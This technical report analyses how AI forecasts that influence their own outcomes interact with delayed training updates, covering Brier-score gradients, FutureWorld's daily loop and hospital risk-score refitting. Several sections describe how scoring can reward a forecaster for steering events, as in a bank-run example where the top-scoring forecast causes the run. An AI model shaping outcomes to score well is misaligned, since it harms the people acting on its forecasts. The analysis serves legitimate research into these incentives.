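# Model version drift between a forecast and its resolution: does credit for influencing the outcome reach later versions?

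## A forecast, its effect on the outcome, and the model that is updated

A probabilistic forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of an event. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.3 that the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. The question's resolution is the moment when the outcome becomes known and the forecast can be scored. It may come hours or years after the forecast.

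Language models now make forecasts of this kind, and developers use the resolved outcomes to train them further. If training continues while a question is open, the version that made the forecast (the issuing version) is earlier than the version whose parameters change when the outcome comes in (the updated version). The version gap is the difference between the two, measured in training updates or by how much their forecasts differ.

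Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on this effect, gives the example of a navigation system that shows drivers the fastest way home from a concert. If enough of them take that route, it jams. The survey also describes US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and spend extra resources on them, so the forecast helps to prevent the failure it predicts.

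Suppose one version of a model publishes a forecast, the forecast helps bring about the outcome, and the resulting score is used to update a later version. It is then unclear which version gets the credit. The update may only teach the later version what happened, or it may also reward that version for its predecessor's influence.

### Scoring a forecast

A common measure of a forecast's quality is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Low is good, so training uses the negative as a reward. A forecast of 0.3 earns −0.49 if the event happens and −0.09 if it does not. If the event has probability q, the forecast earns on average

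S(p, q) = −(q − 2pq + p²).

The same expression is easier to read as −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). The first term is a penalty for missing the true probability, and the second is a penalty for the event's own uncertainty. The second penalty is zero for a certain or an impossible event and largest at q = 1/2, and no forecast can reduce it while q is fixed. With q fixed, the single best forecast is therefore p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

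### When the forecast moves the outcome

The guarantee fails once q depends on p. Let the response function f(p) be the probability that the event happens after forecast p is issued. For tomorrow's temperature, f is constant. For a bank run, f probably increases with p, since a newspaper that puts the risk at 80% gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money. For the school districts, where the event is "fails to graduate", f decreases as p increases.

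If the response function is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a forecast of 0.3 leads to an outcome probability of 0.35, and a forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.6. Only a forecast of 0.4 leads to a probability equal to the forecast. A forecast with f(p) = p is called a fixed point, and it is accurate when its own effect on the outcome is included. A continuous response function always has at least one fixed point, and it has exactly one if the absolute value of its slope stays below some constant less than 1.

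Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, separated two senses in which a model can be the best one under these conditions. They defined both for a model's parameters, but the definitions carry over to a single forecast:

- A forecast is **performatively stable** if no other forecast would score better against the outcome probability that this forecast produces.
- A forecast is **performatively optimal** if no other forecast would score better when each one faces the outcome probability that it would itself produce.

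Under a strictly proper score, "stable" and "fixed point" mean the same thing, but "optimal" usually means something else. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. The chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where X is a feature equal to +1 or −1. The model predicts 1/2 + θX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the chance of heads. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = ε = 0.2 and X = 1, the stable model predicts 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 0.83 and heads comes up only 77% of the time, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188.

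Perdomo and colleagues proved that ordinary retraining, which repeatedly refits a model to the data its last deployment produced, converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't change too much when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Finding the optimum is harder. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that anyone can check stability on a single model, whereas certifying an optimum means comparing every possible model on the data it would induce.

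### Accuracy term and influence credit

The reason the two notions separate is visible in the gradient, that is, in how the score changes when the forecast moves a little. The derivation here is original, though it needs nothing beyond the chain rule. Put q = f(p) into the expected score and differentiate with respect to p:

dS/dp = 2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1).

The accuracy term, 2(f(p) − p), is the whole gradient if one treats the outcome probability f(p) as constant. It moves the forecast p towards the outcome probability and is zero at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

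The influence credit is f′(p)(2p − 1), where f′(p) is the rate at which the outcome probability changes with the forecast, and 2p − 1 is the rate at which the score changes with the outcome probability. A forecast above one half scores better if the event becomes more likely, and one below one half scores better if it becomes less likely. The credit therefore favours changing the forecast in whichever direction raises the probability of the outcome already forecast as more likely. The credit is zero if f is flat, and also at p = 1/2, where both outcomes earn the same score.

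For f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p the numbers are as follows.

| Forecast p | Outcome probability f(p) | Accuracy term | Influence credit | Sum | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.28 |

At p = 0.3 the two terms have opposite signs. Training that passes on only the accuracy term raises the forecast towards the fixed point at 0.4, while training that passes on both terms lowers it. Because the slope is exactly one half, the sum of the terms is −0.1 at every forecast, so the best-scoring forecast is 0, even though the event then happens one time in five. Compared with the accurate forecast of 0.4, a forecast of 0 lowers the score by 0.04 because it is inaccurate and raises it by 0.08 because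 the event is more predictable.

The result is less extreme when the forecast has less influence. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, the fixed point is again 0.4, but the best-scoring forecast is 0.35, which gives the event a probability of 0.3875. A reader would hardly notice the error. The incentive is the same, though, and would grow with the size of the audience.

### Scoring rules do not remove the incentive

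Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that changing the score does not, in general, remove the influence credit. They proved that for any strictly proper score and any point strictly between 0 and 1, some response function with a slope below 1 has that point as its only fixed point, yet a different forecast scores better. If a smooth response function is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability one no interior fixed point is optimal. This is because the accuracy term is already zero at a fixed point, so an interior fixed point can be optimal only if the influence credit happens to be zero there too.

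Oesterheld and colleagues also bounded the error for a yes-or-no question under the quadratic score, which is the Brier score up to rescaling. The optimal forecast differs from the probability it produces by at most the steepest slope of f times the forecast's distance from one half. The two terms of the split cancel at an optimum strictly between 0 and 1, so the error there equals the slope of f at the forecast times that same distance. In the weaker example this is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, as above.

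Their simulations are toy models with linear response functions, so they suggest how large the effect might be but do not measure any real forecaster. For two outcomes, the worst cases reached the bound at slopes up to 0.5. For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random response functions, of which 948 ran to completion. The Euclidean distance between the optimal forecast and the probabilities it led to averaged 0.100. The bound based on slope alone was far too pessimistic in these runs, and the position of the fixed point mattered more than the strength of the influence.

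With two outcomes and a known limit on the slope of f, one can design a score that keeps the error below any chosen level. However, such a score penalizes misreports very unevenly. The design in the proof penalizes a small misreport near 2/3 exponentially more than the same misreport near 1/2, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every score achieving such tight bounds has penalties that vary in this way. A model trained on such a score might forecast well in one range and badly in another. With three or more outcomes, no score can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence when the influence is small.

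Even an accurate forecast can be worrying if several different forecasts would each be accurate once published. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a run, and the response function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where the published forecast matches the resulting probability of a run. The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, −0.09. The forecast with the best expected score, computed here from their formula, is 1. When it is published, readers withdraw their money, the run happens with probability 0.946, and the expected score is −0.054. The best expected score for a forecast near the calm end is about −0.078. Under this score, influence credit would therefore reward causing a bank run.

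According to Oesterheld and colleagues, repeated refitting and repeated gradient descent both lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Both methods hold f(p) fixed while choosing p, then repeat with the new outcome probability. In this report's terms, they keep the accuracy term and discard the influence credit. The fixed point they reach depends on where training starts, not on which one scores best. In the bank-run example, repeated refitting ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above 0.6, though nothing in the procedure selects for the run.

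### A daily loop: FutureWorld

These models represent time only as a sequence of rounds, but in a real system the version gap comes from the timetable. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment that goes through forecast, outcome and update once a day on real events. Its software collects candidate questions from a pool of 72 websites, filters them, and keeps 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day. The model attempts each question four times, with random sampling, so its answers can differ. In each attempt it has to run at least one web search and then give a probability. The system stores the prompt, the searches, what they returned and the final probability for every attempt.

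Forecasting starts at 20:00, and the system looks up the outcomes the following evening. The lookup is at 20:30 in the 15 May 2026 version of the paper, but at the same time as the next release of questions in another version. The system then fills in the missing rewards. The reward for each attempt is its negative Brier score, or −1 if it contains no valid probability. The update uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question and makes the better ones more likely.

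Han and colleagues trained three small open models in this way for eight consecutive days: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Over five days of observation, the system dropped an average of 35.65% of the questions because they had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time.

To measure progress, the researchers saved each day's model and later gave all the saved models the same set of next-day questions. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions generally rose from day to day, while the Brier score and the calibration error (the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) fell. A further test, on a small set of relatively easy questions from one day of a harder benchmark, gave more mixed results. The DeepSeek model's overall score rose from 13.57 to 34.53 and Qwen2.5's rose from 0 to 43.72, but Qwen3's fell from 54.96 to 52.08.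 Qwen2.5's starting score of 0 came mostly from answers in the wrong format, so part of its gain came from better formatting. The results support the modest claim that rewards arriving a day late can train a forecaster.

The order of events within an evening decides which version learns from which forecast. If the new forecasts start at 20:00 and the old outcomes arrive at 20:30, the sequence is this:

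| Evening | Forecasts at 20:00 | Outcomes at 20:30 | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 0 forecasts batch 1 | None yet | None |
| 2 | Version 0 forecasts batch 2 | Batch 1, made by version 0 | Version 0 becomes version 1 |
| 3 | Version 1 forecasts batch 3 | Batch 2, made by version 0 | Version 1 becomes version 2 |
| 4 | Version 2 forecasts batch 4 | Batch 3, made by version 1 | Version 2 becomes version 3 |

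From the second batch onwards, each batch seems to train a version one daily update ahead of the version that made its forecasts. This is an inference from the timetable; Han and colleagues do not discuss it. If the system finished each update before starting the new forecasts, the gap at the start of each update would disappear.

Each daily update also takes more than one step. About 320 of the 500 questions remain after missing answers are excluded, which makes nearly 1,300 stored attempts. With mini-batches of 32, an update takes roughly 10 steps if the batch size counts questions, or 40 if it counts attempts. The learning rate is low, so the two versions probably make similar forecasts, but the paper does not measure this.

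A trainer can correct for such a gap with importance weights, which compare how likely the two versions were to give the stored answer. Han and colleagues don't mention doing this. They modified a training package, verl-tool, and planned to release the modified code later, so we can't tell from the paper alone exactly what code they ran.

The documentation of verl, the underlying library, makes an uncorrected gap plausible. Li (2025) explains in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* that the library normally recomputes its reference probabilities at the start of training, using the current model. The update then measures change from that model, and the version that issued the forecast is left out of the calculation unless the user adds a separate correction. In *Rollout Correction*, Li (2025) describes this correction as an optional setting and warns that many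 training programs for language models wrongly ignore the policy that generated the data. The stored attempts, as Han and colleagues describe them, do not include the probabilities needed to calculate a correction weight, but someone could recompute them from the saved daily models.

FutureWorld illustrates the gap between forecast and resolution, but not the influence of a forecast on the outcome. Han and colleagues do not report that anyone acted on the forecasts, and a stored forecast does not change the temperature in Dallas. For a question like that, f is flat, so the influence credit is zero under any update rule.

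The same timetable would work if a news site published every forecast at 20:05. Suppose one did, for a question with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The issuing version forecasts 0.3, and the probability of the event becomes 0.35. By the next evening, the updated version would have forecast 0.45, but its parameters played no part in producing the 0.35, and changing them now cannot alter a past event. The stored forecast's score still depends on how that forecast affected the outcome, however, and an update built from the score can carry that effect into the new parameters. For each update rule, we therefore need to determine whether the updated version receives only the accuracy term or the influence credit as well.

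## Fitting the updated version to an outcome its predecessor influenced

The simplest update does not use the stored forecast at all. When a question resolves, the training program runs the updated version on the stored question and moves its forecast towards the recorded outcome. Write p_old for the forecast that the issuing version published, and p_new for the forecast that the updated version gives on the same question. With Y for the outcome (1 or 0), the negative Brier score is −(p_new − Y)² and its gradient is 2(Y − p_new). The event had probability f(p_old), because people reacted to the issuing version's forecast. The gradient is therefore, on average,

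2(f(p_old) − p_new).

This derivation is original. The result does not contain the slope of f. Influence credit is always a multiple of that slope, so the update includes no influence credit, regardless of how many training steps separate the versions.

Other smooth, strictly proper scores behave the same way. Their gradient is (Y − p_new) times a weight that depends only on p_new. For the logarithmic score, the usual choice for training language models, the weight is 1/(p_new(1 − p_new)).

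The rule needs a probability that the training program can differentiate, such as the probability a language model gives to the word "yes". FutureWorld uses a different rule, reinforcement learning, and its models write their probability out as text.

### Why the update does not reward influence

Treutlein and Hudson analysed the case without a version gap in a 2023 post that accompanies the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. Their main tool is the stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as constant during differentiation even though it depends on the parameters. They showed that training on the score of a recorded outcome implicitly applies a stop-gradient to f(p).

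This happens because the training program differentiates the score before averaging over outcomes. Differentiating the score for the outcome that occurred gives 2(Y − p), and averaging that over outcomes gives 2(f(p) − p), the accuracy term. Averaging first would give S(p, f(p)), whose derivative also includes the influence credit.

With a version gap, the outcome probability is f(p_old), which does not depend on p_new, so both orders give 2(f(p_old) − p_new). For this update rule, the gap therefore makes it harder to introduce influence credit by accident.

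Treutlein and Hudson proved that small gradient steps of this kind converge to a fixed point if they start close enough to it, the slope of f there is below 1, and the score is suitably curved. They also analyzed a case with a version gap, in which an oracle proposed by Stuart Armstrong in 2018 trains its current forecast on the average score over all past outcomes, which earlier versions influenced. They proved that if the forecasts converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, that value is a fixed point, but they did not prove that the forecasts converge.

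The result depends on differentiating the score itself. A policy gradient, which makes sampled forecasts more likely in proportion to their reward, would estimate the slope of S(p, f(p)) and so restore credit for influencing the outcome.

Timing alone leads to the same conclusion about outcome fitting, because changing the parameters cannot alter a past outcome. Similarly, when a language model learns to predict the next word of an old book, the author has already chosen that word, so the model can improve its score only by predicting more accurately.

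This argument is about what training rewards, and a model may have habits that this training never rewarded. It may have learned to plan around its own effects during other training, or gradient descent may produce a planner because planning is an easy way to make good guesses. Opinions differ on how likely the second possibility is. Planning could be an extra ability that a guessing task does not need, or it could require little beyond the ability to model the world and search for explanations.

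Fitting to outcomes would correct such a model only where its forecasts were inaccurate. If a model steered readers towards the bank run by publishing 0.9, the highest fixed point in that example, the outcomes would match its forecast and the update would not change the model.

The timing argument also requires the outcome to be settled. If a developer lets the updated version help decide how an ambiguous question resolved, that version's parameters can affect the recorded answer.

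### What the updated version inherits

The updated version still learns from an outcome that its predecessor influenced. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p again, suppose the issuing version published 0.8 and the updated version would forecast 0.3. The event happens with probability 0.6. The gradient is +1.4 if it happens and −0.6 if it does not, or +0.6 on average, so training moves the updated version's forecast towards 0.6. If the updated version had published its own 0.3, the event would have had probability 0.35 and the average gradient would have been only +0.1.

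The difference can be written as a separate term:

2(f(p_old) − p_new) = 2(f(p_new) − p_new) + 2(f(p_old) − f(p_new)).

The first part is the accuracy term for the updated version's forecast. The second part, called the inherited shift, arises because the predecessor's forecast was the one published. It is zero if f is flat or if the two versions give the same forecast. Its size is at most twice the steepest slope of f times the difference between the two forecasts.

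| Published forecast p_old | Outcome probability | Accuracy term at p_new = 0.3 | Inherited shift | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

The influence credit for a forecast of 0.3 is −0.2 in every row, but none of these totals include it. The inherited shift follows the predecessor's forecast, whether or not that direction would improve anyone's score. In the first row, the shift exactly cancels the accuracy term, so the updated version would stay at 0.3. It would look perfectly calibrated on its training data but be wrong by 0.05 once it began to publish.

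When f has several fixed points, fitting the updated version to outcomes can preserve the fixed point its predecessor selected. Suppose the issuing version published 0.9 in the bank-run example and the updated version would have forecast 0.1 without this training. Fitting the outcomes moves its forecast towards 0.9. If the forecast moves all the way there, the next published forecast is 0.9 and a run remains likely, even though no update has rewarded any version for causing one.

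### Refitting again and again

A single inherited error might not matter much if later updates removed it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, worked out when they do. In his model, the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and a feedback strength times the deployed prediction. For a single question this is f(p) = a + bp, with b as the feedback strength. Each round refits the model completely to the outcomes of the last deployment, with an optional penalty δ on the squared size of the prediction. The recursion is

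p_next = (a + bp)/(1 + δ),

and it converges from every starting point if and only if |b| < 1 + δ.

Without the penalty, the condition is |b| < 1. The general theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives the same limit here. It requires the data's sensitivity to the model to be smaller than the ratio of the loss's curvature to its smoothness, which is 1 for the Brier score on one question. In the running example, b is 0.5, so the error halves with every refit. The forecasts start at 0.8 and move to 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.425, approaching 0.4.

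The penalty can control feedback of any strength, but it distorts the forecast. With δ = 0.5, the forecast in the running example settles at 0.2, although the event then happens with probability 0.3. Hardt's main result is that penalized retraining finds the direction of the stable signal, however strong the feedback. That is enough to rank videos by quality, but a probability forecast also needs the right magnitude. If b is known, rescaling recovers the accurate forecast, here by doubling 0.2 to 0.4.

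Hardt also showed how to find b from the forecasts of three consecutive models. Each change in the forecast is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change, so if the forecasts are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, b/(1 + δ) is 0.5.

#### Adding a delay

Hardt's recursion fits each model to the outcomes of the one just before it. The extension to delayed outcomes is original. Let d be the policy lag, the number of updates between the issuing version and the version being trained. FutureWorld's timetable suggests d = 1 if one counts daily updates. With complete refits and no penalty,

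p_{t+1} = a + b·p_{t−d}.

The distance from the fixed point is now multiplied by b once every d + 1 updates, or by a factor of |b|^(1/(d+1)) per update. The condition for convergence is still |b| < 1. With b = 0.5, the distance halves at every update if d = 0, at every second update if d = 1, and at every seventh if d = 6.

The delay also splits the process into d + 1 separate chains. With d = 1, even-numbered versions learn only from earlier even-numbered versions, and odd from odd. If f has one fixed point and |b| < 1, the chains converge to it. In the bank-run example, they can settle at different fixed points. If chance puts one chain below 0.6 and the other above it, successive versions will alternate between forecasts near 0.1 and near 0.9, and each forecast will be accurate once published. This fits a theorem of Treutlein and Hudson, which guarantees that the average error vanishes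 under a certain standard of learning but allows forecasts to jump between fixed points forever.

The delay also breaks Hardt's method of estimating b. If the first two versions both forecast 0.8, the sequence with d = 1 is 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5. Each change between consecutive versions is either zero or follows a zero, so the calculation either indicates no feedback or has no result. The method has to compare versions d + 1 updates apart instead.

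#### Small steps

Most training moves the forecast only part of the way. Let s be the fraction of the distance covered in one update:

p_{t+1} = p_t + s(f(p_{t−d}) − p_t).

If |b| < 1, the loop converges for any lag and any s between 0 and 1, because each new distance from the fixed point is at most (1 − s + s|b|) times the largest of the last d + 1 distances, and that factor is below 1. If b is 1 or more, the loop doesn't converge for any lag. Lag affects whether the loop converges only when b is −1 or below, which means that publishing a higher forecast lowers the event's probability by at least as much.

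Take b = −2 and s = 0.2. Without a lag, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, so small steps converge even though a complete refit would double the error each time. With a lag, the error follows e_{t+1} = 0.8e_t − 0.4e_{t−d}. The error's long-run growth factor per update is the size of the largest root of z^(d+1) − 0.8z^d + 0.4 = 0.

| Policy lag d | Growth factor per update | Behaviour |
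|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Converges quickly |
| 1 | 0.63 | Converges with swings |
| 2 | 0.86 | Converges with swings |
| 4 | 0.982 | Swings halve about every 38 updates |
| 5 | 1.002 | Swings double about every 290 updates |
| 10 | 1.027 | Swings double about every 26 updates |

The loop is stable up to d = 4 and unstable from d = 5. Just past the limit, the swings grow so slowly that a developer might watch dozens of updates without noticing. They cannot grow forever, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and f has to flatten out somewhere.

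The limit depends on how far training moves the forecast while outcomes are pending. With s = 0.02, a tenth of the previous step, the same loop is stable up to d = 59. A long wait for resolution therefore does not make the loop unstable if the model changes little during the wait.

Some developers keep old outcomes when they update a model. Hardt studied this for language models trained on a growing pool of real and model-generated text. If each round adds the same amounts of both, the distance from the real distribution falls as t^−a, where t is the number of rounds and a is the real share of the added text. The corresponding calculation for forecasts, also original to this report, assumes that each version fits the average of all outcomes so far, with equally many from every predecessor. The distance then falls roughly as t^−(1−b), where t is now the number of updates. With b = 0.5, reducing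 the distance tenfold takes a hundred times as many updates. Pooling also dampens strongly negative feedback, because each new batch moves the average less than the one before.

All these calculations use average outcomes, but a real question resolves as yes or no. Hardt proved that training on one outcome at a time still converges to the fixed point if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. With a constant step size, the model keeps fluctuating around that point.

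### Refitted risk scores in hospitals

Medical statisticians encountered the inherited shift before it came up in forecasting models. A hospital risk score estimates the chance of, say, an emergency admission. Doctors see the score and treat the patients at highest risk, and analysts later refit it to the outcomes. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, pointed out that the second score then estimates f(p_old), the risk of patients whose doctors were using the first. When the hospital replaces the first score with the second, the estimate no longer describes the current patients, because their doctors are not using the first score.

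Their example is a drug that raises the risk of admission. The first score reflects this risk, so doctors take patients off the drug and admissions fall. A score refitted to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes underestimates the drug's danger, and doctors who rely on it may leave the next patients on the drug.

Liley and colleagues assumed that a higher score brings more treatment and that treatment lowers risk, so the response function slopes downwards and has exactly one fixed point. They also assumed that every score fits its data perfectly and that each round has new patients. If the slope at the fixed point is −1 or below, the scores do not converge unless they start exactly there, and they end up alternating between two values. For example, with a response of 1.2 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1, and a first score of 0.45, complete refits produce 0.3, 0.6, 0, 1, 0,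 1 and so on. Once the scores alternate between 0 and 1, each has the largest possible error, because a score of 0 leads to a risk of 1 and a score of 1 leads to a risk of 0.

Better statistical methods may not solve the problem. Liley and colleagues constructed a case in which each new fitting method would be more accurate if nobody acted on the scores, yet performance in use gets worse. A hospital could then reject an improved model because its results look worse. Even when the scores converge, they generally don't converge to the ones that would prevent the most harm for a given budget. Liley and colleagues accept plain refitting where nobody acts on a score, or where accuracy is the only aim and the scores converge.

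Their most practical remedy is a randomly chosen hold-out group of patients for whom the hospital computes no score. Outcomes in that group show the risk without any influence from the model, but the patients in it lose whatever benefit the score would have brought.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) quantified the problem in a simulation using 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes the scenarios. In one, the researchers retrained a model after its predictions had affected care. In another, they built a new model to predict death after a model for kidney injury was already in use.

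The researchers set each death-prediction model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. According to HealthDay, the model lost 9 to 39 percent specificity after a single retraining. The death-prediction model built after the kidney model lost 8 to 15 percent. The second result matters for forecasting because a developer who tracks only a model's own past forecasts would miss the influence of a different model with a different target.

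The admissions were real, but the effect of the predictions on care was simulated, so the losses depend on how the researchers modelled that effect. The direction of the losses matches the derivation above. Successful treatment breaks the link between the warning signs and death, so the refitted model gives the signs too little weight.

Later clinical work has focused more on feedback in the opposite direction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that decides who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine does the work of the lungs. The model excludes patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant gets a prediction of 9%, is refused ECMO, and dies. After several years of such refusals, the retrained model predicts 0%.

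The response function in this example jumps at 10%. When the model's forecast is below that, the hospital withholds the treatment that might have proved it wrong, and refitting lowers the forecast further. The retrained forecast of 0% is accurate for patients the hospital refuses to treat. Balcarcel and colleagues add that improvements in the machine would go unnoticed, since the hospital no longer tries it on these patients. They consider such loops a particular risk when a long time passes between prediction and outcome.

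A model's accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes this point for a model that is deployed once and never updated. Such a model can keep performing well while its use harms patients, and a drop in its ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients can be a sign that its use is helping them.

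Refitting looks much better where no one acts on the forecasts. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model for emergency patients on data from 2018 to 2023. The chance that the model ranked a patient who was admitted above one who was not averaged 0.875 when it was trained only on 2016 and 2017 data, and 0.893 when it was retrained every six months. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that weekly retraining improved the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.113, compared with no retraining. Both studies were simulations on existing records, so the forecasts could not have changed any admission. With f flat, the inherited shift is zero, and newer data describe newer patients better.

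### Finding the inherited shift in the data

A trainer who sees outcomes under only one published forecast learns the value of f at that forecast but not its slope. A poor fit could mean that the predecessor changed the world or that the world changed for other reasons. Refitting treats every error as the result of other reasons, and Liley and colleagues trace the problem to that assumption.

One remedy, suggested here and not taken from a study, is to include the published forecast in the updated version's input. Training then teaches it that such an event happens 60% of the time after a published forecast of 0.8, which remains true. To issue its own forecast, it has to look for a p that equals its estimate of f(p), the probability of the event after a forecast of p is published. But published forecasts are high for questions where the event was likely anyway, so comparing high forecasts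 with low ones would mix up the effect of the forecast with the reasons for it.

Random variation in the published forecasts solves that problem. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test that assigns yes-or-no predictions by coin toss and compares how often the event follows each one. They cite Adam and colleagues, who found that false positives increase when people rely too heavily on a model that is later trained on data it made predictions about.

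Gower-Winter and Krempl also derive the smallest group size at which their test should detect an effect. If the event follows one prediction with probability α₀ and the other with probability α₁, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases at the usual 5% significance level. The formula assumes that the effect is the same for every case.

Suppose a site randomly published either 0.3 or 0.4 on questions with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The event would then occur with probability 0.35 or 0.40, and the formula gives about 720 questions per group. With that many questions, the expected test result is right at the significance threshold, so the experiment would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly 1,470 questions per group. FutureWorld resolves about 320 questions a day, so it would need a little over nine days for a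 test of that size. For a forecaster that handles a few dozen questions a year, the inherited shift might never be detected.

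## Applying a gradient computed on the old version

To fit an outcome, the training program computes a gradient on the updated version. It could instead compute the gradient on the version that issued the forecast and add the result to the updated version's parameters.

Engineers call a gradient computed on an old version of the model "stale", but they also use the word for a fresh gradient computed on old data. Old data is common in reinforcement learning for language models, where some machines generate answers with an outdated copy of the model while others train the current one. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of updates between refreshes of that copy. They found that the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to this number for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They distinguish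 their problem from delayed gradients because old data changes which examples the model learns from and how the update weights them. FutureWorld's daily updates also compute a fresh gradient on old forecasts.

### From the stored forecast to the update

An update with an old gradient has four steps:

1. The issuing version, with parameters θ_old, publishes the forecast p_old. The system stores θ_old, or the intermediate values (activations) that the gradient calculation needs.
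2. Other training changes the parameters to θ_new.
3. The question resolves as Y. The system computes the gradient of the negative Brier score at θ_old, which is 2(Y − p_old)∇p(θ_old). Here ∇p(θ_old) describes how the old forecast changes with each parameter.
4. The system multiplies this gradient by the learning rate and adds it to θ_new.

The outcome affects the update only through the number Y − p_old, so instead of storing the old weights, the system could compute ∇p(θ_old) on the day of the forecast and store that. Storing the weights takes less space if the version answered many questions, because the same copy can be used for all of them.

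In the running example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, p_old = 0.8 and p_new = 0.3. With the forecast itself as the only parameter, the old gradient is +0.4 if the event happens and −1.6 if it does not. The event has probability 0.6, so the average gradient is −0.4.

| Gradient | Formula | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old gradient | 2(f(p_old) − p_old) | −0.4 |
| Fitting the outcome afresh | 2(f(p_old) − p_new) | +0.6 |
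| Accuracy term for the updated version's own forecast | 2(f(p_new) − p_new) | +0.1 |

The old gradient has the wrong sign for the updated version. The issuing version's forecast was 0.2 too high, and −0.4 was the right correction for it, but the updated version's forecast is too low. Lowering it further moves it away from the observed frequency of 0.6, from the frequency of 0.35 that it would itself produce, and from the fixed point at 0.4.

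The old gradient differs from the fresh one by −2(p_old − p_new), which is −1.0 here. This difference does not depend on f, so it also arises when forecasting tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, where the inherited shift is zero.

An old gradient also makes delay more dangerous when training repeats. With a policy lag of d updates and a step fraction s, the forecast follows

p_{t+1} = p_t + s(f(p_{t−d}) − p_{t−d}).

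If f has slope b, below 1, this loop converges only if s(1 − b) < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). The loop is original to this report, but the stability condition is standard for recursions of this form. With s = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the loop is stable up to d = 15 and unstable from d = 16. If nobody reacts to the forecasts (b = 0), it is unstable from d = 8. Fitting afresh converges for any lag with both values of b. With old gradients, the program keeps correcting an error for d updates after the error is gone, so the forecast overshoots.

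### How wrong an old gradient can be

Old gradients are nevertheless common in large training runs, because a small change in the parameters usually changes the gradient only a little. Mathematicians express this as smoothness. For some constant L,

‖∇F(θ_new) − ∇F(θ_old)‖ ≤ L‖θ_new − θ_old‖,

where F is the average score. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Demystifying Pipeline Parallelism*, also bound the distance on the right. If the learning rate is γ and no gradient in an update is larger than G, then d updates move the parameters by at most γdG, so the error is at most LγdG. In the running example, L is 2 and the forecasts differ by 0.5, which gives a bound of 1.0, exactly the error found above.

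The bound assumes that both versions face the same objective. If forecasts affect outcomes, there is also the inherited shift, which the bound does not cover. In the example, this shift is +0.5, which cancels half of the stale gradient's error relative to the updated version's own accuracy term. With a different response function, the shift could add to the error.

Ilin and Richtárik also proved a convergence guarantee for a simplified form of delayed training. The delay adds a penalty of (LγdG)² to the average squared gradient, so doubling the delay quadruples the penalty at the same learning rate.

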